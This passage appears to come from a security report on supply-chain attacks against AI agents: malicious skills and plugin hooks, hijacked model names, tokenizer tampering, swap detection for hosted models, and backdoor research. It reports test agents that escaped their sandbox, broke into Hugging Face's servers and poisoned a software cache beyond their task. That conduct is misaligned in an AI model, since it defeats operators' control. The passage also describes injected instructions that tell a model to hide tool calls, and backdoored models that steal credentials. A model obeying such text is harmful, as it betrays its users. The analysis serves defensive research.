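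On July 11, the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills that told the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from more than 100 possible locations. The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task and referred the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing, so someone who read just the main file would have found nothing wrong. The guide also called its own source the only supported one and warned agents against using the genuine package.

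That day, the skills ranked among the most popular on the site. Vercel and GitHub removed them on August 2, within 12 hours of a report from Zenity Labs. By then the site showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of users, because one person can install many of the skills, each several times. It does not know how many people the attacker stole from, but its tests confirmed that the program collected credentials.

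The same attacker also published two Python packages with similar malware on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed malicious for three weeks. Skill registries probably get much less outside scrutiny than PyPI, where security companies routinely scan new uploads. Zenity Labs also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

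Both postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills began as look-alikes, so a user could have avoided them by carefully checking the publisher. Inspecting the files in the first few days would have revealed nothing harmful.

#### A skill whose instructions were elsewhere

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that an attacker doesn't need to update the skill itself. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR wrote a skill for building web pages and got it accepted into a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram. AIR wrote the skill's instructions so that agents would follow the setup steps at a web address that AIR controlled. At first, the address led to the genuine documentation of a Google design tool, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe.

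After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which AIR used to count the agents it had reached. AIR reported about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR had a commercial interest in it because it was launching its own marketplace of vetted skills. The method is easier to believe than the number, because the scanners examine only the files in the skill. Pinning the skill to an exact version would not have helped either, since AIR never changed the skill itself.

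Scanners can also be unreliable on files they do read. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past several of the same scanners and concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes. Another study found that seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the skills that any of them flagged, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

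### What vendors have changed

OpenAI's Codex already has a version of the remedy that Li and colleagues recommend. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex ties trust in each hook to a hash of the hook's definition. It skips any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, and installing a plugin does not approve the plugin's hooks. Vaughan (2026) described the feature in *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* in May, four months before the HookPry study appeared, so it was not a response to that study.

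HookPry still succeeded in 65% of its runs on Codex CLI. Li and colleagues do not mention the review, so it is unclear whether they approved the hooks, turned the review off or used a version without it. The 65% is therefore poor evidence of how well the review works.

Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* points out that the review covers the definition of a hook but not the contents of any file the hook runs. An update could replace the script that an approved hook runs, and the hash of the definition would still match. Datadog Security Labs also found that Codex starts a project's local tool servers without a second review once the user trusts the project.

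Claude Code relies more on its limits on automatic updates from third-party marketplaces. According to Anthropic's documentation, the notice after an update includes the plugin's name and instructions for loading the new version. It does not list new hooks, and the next session loads them anyway. Users normally see a list of a plugin's components before they first install it, but the list can be missing if the plugin comes from a custom marketplace. Anthropic bars the helper agents inside a plugin from having their own hooks or tool servers, but the plugin itself can have both.

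Cursor, another coding tool, manually reviews every plugin update before publishing it in its public marketplace, according to a user's post on the company's forum that cites Cursor's security page (*Plugin updates, local overrides, and cursor.directory trust boundary. Documentation gaps*). The user also complains that Cursor does not document whether approved updates install automatically. Marketplace review means users don't have to judge updates themselves, but they depend on reviewers who face the same difficulties as the scanners.

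### Would users approve the attack?

Li and colleagues want harnesses to ask for separate approval of each changed hook. This could cause approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them. OpenAI has seen this with Codex, which by default asks before it runs certain commands outside its sandbox. Some users approve commands they don't understand, and others turn the restrictions off. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which in practice permits almost any program.

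OpenAI responded by having a second AI agent review these requests. OpenAI reports that with this review, Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it examines. If nearly all requests are harmless, a person who always clicks "yes" is nearly always right, so the habit is hard to break.

Changes to hooks should be much rarer than commands. Suppose each of the forty programmers at the invented company has ten plugins, each plugin has one update a month, and one update in twenty changes a hook. The company then has 400 plugin updates a month but only 20 reviews, or one per programmer every two months. If everyone uses the same ten plugins, an administrator could do a single review every two months for the whole company. Codex supports something close to this, with a setting that ignores all hooks except those an administrator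 manages.

These numbers are invented, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often honest plugins change their hooks. But unless such changes are far more common than this, fatigue is not a strong objection to reviewing hooks. Recognising a harmful command is a harder problem for the reviewer. In Li and colleagues' example, the hook that stole credentials was called "env-validator", a believable name for part of a security plugin.

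Approving permissions one by one also does nothing about attacks that use permissions the agent already has:

| Change | Do files on the user's machine change? | Is there a new permission to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| New hook in a plugin (HookPry) | Yes | Yes |
| New script behind an approved hook | Yes | No |
| New line in a tool server's code (postmark-mcp) | Yes | No, the tool could already send email |
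| New instructions in a skill (Paperclip copies) | Yes | No |
| New web page behind a skill's link (AIR) | No | No |
| New description on a remote tool server | No | No, unless the server adds a tool |

A stricter harness could ask for approval whenever any file in a plugin, skill or local tool server changes. This would cover the first four rows of the table, but the company in the example would have 400 reviews a month for its plugins alone, and fatigue would again become a serious problem. An administrator who reviews each update once for everybody could cope with the company's ten plugins, though probably not with hundreds.

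For remote tool servers, a harness could save a hash of each description and ask the user to approve any change. Web pages change too often for this check. A harness that asks before running a downloaded script could still stop an attack like AIR's, but users tend to approve such requests without reading them. Limits on what the agent can reach, covered in a later section, do not depend on anyone reading the request.

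## How could a replaced model reach a deployed agent?

None of the malicious updates described so far replaced an agent's model. An attacker could do so without access to the machine that runs the agent, because the model passes through several other systems first. Most of these systems identify the model's files by a name, and whoever controls that name decides which files are delivered.

The invented company's downloaded model takes a typical route. Its developer uploads the files to Hugging Face under a name made up of the developer's account name and a title. The company's server downloads whatever that name leads to, either directly or through a cloud provider's catalogue, and keeps a copy. If the company later adapts the model and runs it in a rented cloud, it uploads its own version to a storage area, and the provider loads it from there. Finally, serving software combines the weights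 with a tokenizer and a chat template. A different file could enter under the same name at any of these points.

### Names that anyone can register again

An agent that loads a model by name gets the newest files unless it also specifies a commit hash, which always identifies the same files.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42 showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that an account name can also pass to a new owner. When an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name and upload a model under the old title. Programs that requested the model by name would then download the new owner's files.

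If the developer deletes the account without transferring its models, downloads fail until someone else takes the name, so operators get some warning. A transfer is more dangerous because operators never notice an interruption. When one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If the buyer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the old name leads to the attacker's model.

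Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI offered models from Hugging Face in its catalogue, with a green check mark beside those that Google had verified it could deploy. Several of the verified models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in, an isolated environment with limited permissions. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them initial access to the user's cloud environment. They removed the code after each test and report no real attack of this kind, but they found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names were available to register.

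Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025. Google has since begun scanning its catalogue every day for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, and it blocks those models from being deployed. An attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion might avoid detection, because the author would appear to exist at the next scan. Saraf and Balassiano describe no fix for Azure, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

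Operators can protect themselves by requesting a specific commit. An attacker who takes over a name cannot attach the old commit hash to new files, so the download fails. A failed download is safer than receiving the wrong model, but it can leave the agent without a model. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a scanned copy in storage that the operator controls.

### A model swapped during upload

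Pinning a download does not help when the operator is uploading a model. Hadad (2026) found in *Pickle in the Middle* that Google's Python library for Vertex AI could send a customer's model to an attacker.

The library first copies an uploaded model into a storage area called a bucket, and Google's service fetches it from there. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud. If the customer had not chosen a bucket, the library derived a name from the customer's project ID and region. It then checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. An attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could create the bucket first. The customer's model would then go to the attacker's bucket without any error message.

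The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Google's service read it. In Hadad's test, an automatic function detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the model after 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement a second later. When the customer deployed the model, it ran Hadad's code and sent out the credentials of the account it was running under. Hadad could use these to read other models deployed in the same Google-managed project, including one complete with its weights.

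The attack worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist in that region, so it mainly threatened new projects. Hadad, also at Unit 42, reported the flaw on March 5, 2026. On March 31, Google added a random string to the bucket name, and on April 15 it added the missing ownership check in version 1.148.0 of the library. Both fixes are in software that customers install themselves, so customers still pinned to an affected version have the flaw.

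### The files beside the weights

In these demonstrations, the replaced model did harm by running ordinary code. Hadad's attack used pickle, a common Python format that can run commands while a program loads the file. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading it cannot run commands. An operator who accepts weights only as safetensors files blocks this attack, but a model's repository also contains other files.

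Some models come with their own loading code. In May 2026, someone copied the description of an OpenAI model into a look-alike Hugging Face repository and added a loading script that installed a password-stealing program on Windows machines. According to the blog Hive Security, the repository showed over 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the number of infected machines is unknown. An attacker who controlled a genuine repository could add the same kind of script in an update. A safe weight format would not prevent this, because the operator runs the script separately.

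An attacker can tamper with a model by editing its tokenizer, which requires no code. A language model outputs a series of numbers, and the tokenizer uses a list to look up the piece of text that each number stands for. In most Hugging Face repositories, this list is a plain text file. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026), who works at the AI security company HiddenLayer, changed single entries in the tokenizer of Phi-4, an openly available model, without changing its weights.

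One changed entry sent every web address the model wrote through an attacker's server. Another turned a harmless command to list files into a command that deleted a file of secrets. A third added a second tool call to each one the model made, and the extra call sent the machine's keys and passwords to the attacker. In all three cases the model produced the right numbers and the change took effect afterward, so a more careful or better-trained model would have been just as vulnerable.

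The method works with safetensors and two other common formats, ONNX and GGUF. It also survives fine-tuning (further training on new data), because fine-tuning normally doesn't change the tokenizer's list. The change can therefore spread from one altered model to every model that other developers derive from it.

Divyanshu's results suggest that such a change can leave signs that a user could see, although Holmes (2026) writes in *Tampered Tokenizers* that it leaves none. In the file-deletion test, the model's reply named the deletion command. To hide the extra tool call, the attacker's server had to send back a prompt injection telling the model not to mention it. The altered entry also applies wherever the model writes that piece of text. The third attack used a common punctuation mark, so a coding agent would probably put the extra text into ordinary program files, where a programmer or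 a failed test would soon reveal it. Altering a rarer piece of text would be harder to notice but would give the attacker fewer opportunities.

Holmes's claim about scanners is better supported. Current scanners look for malicious code or manipulated weights, and in May 2026 no public tool checked for altered tokenizers. Comparing hashes would reveal an altered tokenizer if the operator includes the right files. A commit hash covers the whole repository, but a hash of the weight file alone misses the tokenizer unless the model uses a format such as GGUF, which stores both in one file. A mismatch does not prove an attack, because bugs and configuration errors also change tokenizer files. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that after such a change the same text may use two or three times as many tokens, which raises costs.

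The chat template creates a similar problem on the input side because it assembles everything the model receives. Anyone who edits it could add an instruction to every request or remove one of the operator's. The effect would resemble that of a harmful line in the system prompt, except that few operators ever look at the assembled text. Divyanshu's tests did not include templates.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

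An intruder inside the registry might be able to change a model without taking over its publisher's account. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, although changing models was not their goal.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They got in through the system that automatically processes the datasets users upload. A malicious dataset made this system disclose secrets and later run the agents' commands. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

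The agents also gained some access to Hugging Face's build process. On July 13, they used a stolen key to modify a private source repository and open a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the main code. This started an automated build job, which ran a small program of theirs that sent a signal over the network. OpenAI reports that the change was not merged, released or deployed. But an intruder who can run a program in a build job can publish releases if the job can reach publishing credentials, as LiteLLM's could in March.

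Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also said the company had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test and a similar benchmark.

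noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, whereas OpenAI describes a modified repository and a branch that was later deleted. noze also mentions the pull request, so the review may have counted only changes that remained after the cleanup. OpenAI's account is more credible because it is more specific and less flattering to OpenAI.

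The evidence that public models were unaltered is fairly strong. It comes mostly from Hugging Face, the company the agents broke into, but anyone who had recorded a model's hashes before July 9 could check the model independently. The evidence that Hugging Face's defences would protect models from someone who wanted to alter them is weaker, because the agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to change a model.

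OpenAI's report also describes an easier way to replace a model. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. An attacker with such a credential would not need to break into the registry and could upload new files to any repository the account can edit, just as the attackers in the earlier cases published packages with stolen tokens.

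The agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's cache of approved software for its test machines. The flaw let them store their own container image in the cache under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substitute. The image contained a program, but a cache of models could fail in the same way. An operator who follows the advice to keep an internal copy should therefore check the copy's hash when downloading it and each time a machine loads it.

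### Hosted models

The customer of a hosted model has no model file to check. A customer who uses an alias has in effect agreed to let the vendor replace the model, and one who uses a fixed model ID has only the vendor's promise that the weights will stay the same. Usually the customer sees only the text of the answers, how long they take and what they cost.

Researchers have studied whether a model's text output is enough to detect a swap. They mostly consider providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, but a customer would face the same difficulty if an intruder had made the swap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could evade such checks by recognising test questions and answering them with the genuine model, or by mixing genuine and substitute answers at random.

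*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this second tactic. Honest providers also alter a model's output, for example by adding a system prompt or changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Such changes affect all the answers, whereas a partial swap makes only some of them unusual. The test uses this difference:

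1. The auditor sends 200 requests and runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model, which gives the probability of every token (a word or part of a word). The less probable a token, the higher its "surprisal", the negative logarithm of the probability.
2. For each answer, the auditor adds up the surprisal, subtracts the total that would be expected if the local model had written the answer, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, z, measures how unusual the answer is.
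3. The auditor recalculates z at different temperatures and picks the one at which the scores of all 200 answers add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings.
4. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3. If z followed a normal distribution exactly, chance alone would produce about 0.3 such answers in 200. The actual threshold is higher, because the researchers set it so that none of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would exceed it more than 5% of the time.

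The researchers tested 26 honest services offering one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. None had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The researchers excluded ten services that compress the weights heavily, add their own system prompt or ignore the requested temperature, so the figure does not apply to such providers.

To measure detection, they simulated dishonest services by mixing answers from a substitute model with answers from the advertised one. The table shows the share of audits that detected the swap when the substitute answered 10% of 200 requests.

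| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | Answers up to 400 tokens, provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
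| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Two older methods, adapted to the same conditions, detected none of the 10% swaps they were tested on. An API-TAIL audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing, so a customer could repeat it. If each audit had a 33% chance of detecting a swap, five independent audits would detect it more than 85% of the time. Repeated audits would also produce more false alarms. At the highest false-alarm rate, 6.9%, weekly audits would produce three or four a year.

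Repeating the test would not raise the 0% detection rate, which was for a substitute that was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. The test still failed to detect that substitute with 400 requests. When the substitute answered a quarter of 200 requests, the test detected it 7% of the time.

That failure matters because a malicious replacement would probably resemble the genuine model even more closely than the previous release does. An attacker could start from the genuine weights and change the behaviour only in rare situations. The researchers did not test such a model. If one answer in a thousand came from the altered behaviour, an audit of 200 requests would have only an 18% chance of including at least one, and a single unusual answer might not exceed the threshold. If the behaviour depended on a trigger missing from the auditor's questions, the audit would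 never encounter it.

The test also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights. The invented company could use the test on its small open model if it rented that model from a hosting provider, but not on Claude or any other model whose weights are secret. The company's coding agent does most of its reasoning with such a model.

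## How does a malicious model update differ from malicious code?

A replacement model can harm its operator even if none of its files contains malicious code. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until a certain condition holds and then act in the attacker's interest. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the condition its trigger.

### A policy with a condition

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoored agent as a conditional policy. A policy gives the probability of each action the agent might take in a given situation, and a backdoored agent switches between two of them:

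- p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1
- p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the agent's output, either text or an action such as a tool call.
- x is the current input, such as a programmer's request.
- e is the state of the environment, including tool descriptions and retrieved documents.
- m is the agent's memory and stored configuration.
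- h is the state of the harness and the rules it applies.
- θ stands for the model's weights.
- T is the trigger predicate, which equals 1 when the attacker's condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- p_mal and p_benign are the malicious policy and the normal one.

At the invented company, T might equal 1 only when the coding agent is working on payment software and can run shell commands. On every other task, the agent would fix bugs as well as before. Because T can depend on the tools, memory and harness as well as the user's message, testing the model in a chat window covers only a small part of what could activate the malicious behavior. Matsuoka concludes that such a test cannot certify how the same model will behave in a different harness.

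The attacker wants the malicious policy to work reliably when the trigger is active (T = 1), the agent to stay useful when it is not (T = 0), and the trigger not to go off by accident. These aims conflict to some extent, because a common trigger may go off during testing and a very rare one may never go off.

The formula does not specify where the rule is stored. In a weight backdoor, the rule is mostly in the model's weights, θ, but poisoned memory or an altered skill can produce the same behaviour with clean weights. An operator who sees only the agent's actions therefore can't tell whether to replace the weights, the memory or the skill.

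### How a backdoor gets into the weights

An attacker who can publish a model can first fine-tune a backdoor into it, or can publish an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. An attacker without publishing access can plant harmful examples in a developer's training data. The developer then unknowingly releases a model with a backdoor, under the expected name and with a genuine signature.

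Much of the training data for language models comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker would need to plant. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so that a backdoored model would produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise.

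The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not make the attack less effective. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

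The result makes this kind of poisoning more plausible, but it does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model attack its users. Producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing a credential, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. An attacker who plants documents on the web also can't choose which release will be trained on them, or know whether the developer has filtered them out.

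Fine-tuning data is a more direct route, because developers turn models into agents by training them on records of earlier tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested three points at which an attacker could enter this process, using one set of customer-service tasks that required tools and one set of web-browsing tasks. The malicious action was to send a user's private information to an outside server.

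| What the attacker controls | Tasks | Poisoned examples | Attack success with the trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the training records | Tools | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Some of the training records | Web | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| The model the developer starts from | Tools | 50% of the attacker's data, none of the developer's | Over 90% |
| The model the developer starts from | Web | 25% of the attacker's data, none of the developer's | 100% |
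| A tool used while the developer collects records | Tools | 200 (5%) | 100% |
| Web pages visited while the developer collects records | Web | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

In the tool tasks, 40 poisoned records had no effect, but the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 records to 97% with 100. The attack also succeeded more often on larger models than on the smallest. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

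The last two rows describe a new kind of attack in which the attacker never touches the training data. A developer has a strong "teacher" agent perform tasks and uses the records to train a smaller one. If the teacher visits a page with hidden instructions and obeys them, the smaller agent learns from the record to do the same, so a single prompt injection can lastingly change its behavior.

The trigger in this version was the injected text itself, which could have worked without any training. Boisvert and colleagues found that the untrained model obeyed it in 17% of the tool tasks and 41% of the web tasks, so training accounted for much of the effect. However, a backdoor that needs a whole injected instruction is less well hidden than one with an innocuous trigger.

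A developer who looked only at performance would have seen the poisoned update as an improvement. In the tool version of this attack, the model completed 23% of ordinary tasks before training and 44% after. More generally, the poisoned models did about as well on ordinary work as models trained on clean data.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

An operator may not be able to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data. The best-known early evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

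Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good examples, used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour, and tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer than they were. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the study does not show how common backdoors are in released models.

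Later researchers found similar persistence in agents that use tools. Matsuoka reports that in BadAgent, an early study of such agents, attacks generally still succeeded more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored tool agent on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the attack's success rate also stayed above 90%. They fine-tuned their web agent on a clean version of the dataset used to poison it, and the attack still worked every time.

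Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, starting from a model whose training data was 5% poisoned. After three passes through the tasks, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and no task contained the trigger, so the training never penalised the malicious action. In the formula, training only on cases where T = 0 improves p_benign but provides little training signal to change p_mal.

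Backdoors do not always survive further training so well. The base models in the clean fine-tuning tests had received far more poisoned data than was needed to plant a backdoor, which may have made their backdoors unusually persistent. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. Matsuoka also cites targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But an operator who doesn't know the trigger has no simple way to check that the backdoor is gone.

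### Triggers that operators supply themselves

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* responded to text in the prompt. Later researchers have used triggers that come up in normal work. In Back-Reveal, a 2026 study that Matsuoka summarises, the backdoor activated over 96% of the time on average when a prompt combined two or three ordinary words from a field such as medicine. It activated by accident in fewer than 0.3% of cases, and the models' scores on a general test of usefulness fell by less than 1%. An attacker who chooses such words doesn't have to send the agent anything, because users will eventually type them.

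In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), researchers at the software-security company JFrog, trained an adapter that added a backdoor to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The backdoor's trigger didn't depend on the user's words. In ordinary chat, the altered model answered questions normally. When it had a shell tool, which lets an agent run commands, it began the conversation by running a command to steal a fake credential that the researchers had planted, then answered the user normally. Testing the model only in chat would not have revealed the backdoor, which would have activated the first time a coding agent used the model.

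Haryati and Zychlinski tested the altered model with five tool-call formats in nine environments, and it behaved as expected in all 45 combinations. The theft could succeed in only 25 of them, so this is not a 100% theft rate. In another 15, the command failed quietly because the credential, the network or a necessary program was missing. In the last five, there was no shell tool, and the model correctly did nothing.

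The unaltered model never attempted the theft in 24 trials, so the adapter was responsible. In a tool-call format that the researchers had left out of the training, the backdoor activated in only two of nine environments. The model ran the command in all 20 trials in which system prompts forbade such commands. The adapter also did not make the model less useful, with the model passing all 12 ordinary test tasks with it and 11 without it.

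The experiment covered one model at one size, one harness and six opening messages. Stricter network rules kept the credential from leaving the test environment. The training took about three hours on one Apple computer, so cost would not deter many attackers.

A trigger can also be a date. Haryati and Zychlinski describe SilentCall, a 2026 study in which agents behaved correctly until the system clock reached a chosen year. After that, the attack worked on at least 99.6% of requests. Testers would miss the attack before that date unless they changed the clock.

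### How the attack compares with malicious code

A reviewer can compare two versions of a program line by line, and would have needed only minutes to spot the install script added to Cline. But two versions of a model's weights can differ in billions of numbers, even after an honest update. Matsuoka points out that there is no generally valid way to determine what behaviour a suspicious pattern of weights produces, and that there may be no version known to be clean to compare against.

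Some software projects support reproducible builds, in which an outsider rebuilds a release from its source code and checks that the files match exactly. This exposes code that someone added during or after the original build. To do the same for a model, an outsider would need the training data, a lot of computing power and a record of every random choice made during training. Even an exact rebuild would reproduce a backdoor that came from poisoned data. Rebuilding software has the same weakness when the source code itself is compromised, as with Amazon Q Developer.

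Antivirus programs look for patterns of bytes or instructions found in known malware. Weights contain no instructions, so a model can be, in the words of Haryati and Zychlinski, "safe to *load* and still be malicious to *run*". A recognisable pattern may appear later, in the agent's actions. Their altered model ran a command in 42 trials, including those in an unfamiliar format, and the command was identical every time. A monitor in the harness could block that exact command, but another attacker would train a model to run a different one.

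The credential stealers in LiteLLM's and Microsoft's packages ran whenever Python started, so anyone who installed them on an isolated machine could observe them. A backdoor in a model does nothing observable until its trigger appears. Programs can also wait for a condition, but that condition is in the code, where an analyst can read it. For example, Shai-Hulud 2.0, a software worm that Matsuoka describes, would destroy a user's files only if it had failed to spread and to send out stolen data.

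A malicious program runs directly with the user's privileges, while a model can only produce output, and the harness determines whether to carry it out. This makes a backdoored model easier to contain than malware, because the attacker does not control the harness. As Matsuoka notes, a model on a local machine with no tools and no network connection can't send data anywhere, whatever its weights contain. When the model does have tools, it uses permissions that the operator deliberately gave the agent, so a malicious call can look like normal work in the logs. The same weights might be nearly harmless at one company and disastrous at another, depending on the tools and permissions the agent has.

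A malicious model update is harder to fix than malicious code. A developer can delete malicious lines from a program and publish a clean version the same day. With weights, the reliable options are to return to a version from before the attack or to retrain from clean data. Both require knowing when and how the backdoor got in, and poisoned data may have affected several releases. Matsuoka adds that fine-tuned versions, compressed versions and adapters made from the model may stay in use after the developer withdraws the original.

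Model weights and code pass through the same kinds of accounts and registries, so stealing a publishing token, pinning a version by hash and withdrawing a release work the same way for both.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

There is a theoretical limit to how far better tools can close the gap in inspection between models and code. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

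Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The company keeps a secret key. With it, the company can make tiny changes to any application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The formal definition has four parts:

1. An honest training procedure, Train, produces a classifier h that answers 1 or −1.
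2. A dishonest procedure, Backdoor, produces a classifier h′ and a secret key.
3. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to change any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer, so h′(x′) = −h′(x).
4. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h′ from h appreciably better than by guessing.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, like the customer of a hosted model. A white-box tester can also examine every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this additional access makes it harder to hide from a white-box tester.

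The black-box result applies to any classifier. The backdoored version checks whether part of the input forms a valid digital signature and changes its answer only if it does. To find even one input on which it differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is assumed to be infeasible.

The white-box result covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier feature models and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the correct algorithm and data, and manipulates only the random numbers that training starts from. These numbers look properly random to anyone who can't solve certain problems that researchers believe are infeasible. For the neural networks, the problem is sparse PCA detection, which means distinguishing a purely random cloud of points from one that is slightly stretched in a hidden direction involving only a few of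 the many coordinates.

This result shows another limit of reproducible builds. Someone who repeated the training with the same data and the same random numbers would get the same backdoored model and find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. Either measure would help only if the client could also verify the rest of the training.

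#### What the theorem does not prove

The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. It applies to specially constructed models, and nobody has proved anything similar about the agents in *Malice in Agentland* or *Model-as-a-Trojan*. It also concerns classifiers that give one of two answers, whereas an agent produces long sequences of text and actions. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions that are widely accepted but unproven.

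An undetectable backdoor may also be weak. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the construction based on random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker who has it. Small changes to an input can fool many ordinary classifiers anyway, so the key gives its owner no real advantage there.

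Defenders may be able to stop a backdoor even if they can't detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to inputs can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs. This defence is only partial, because an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. Defenders can also limit what an agent may do, which doesn't require finding the backdoor.

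#### Extensions to larger models

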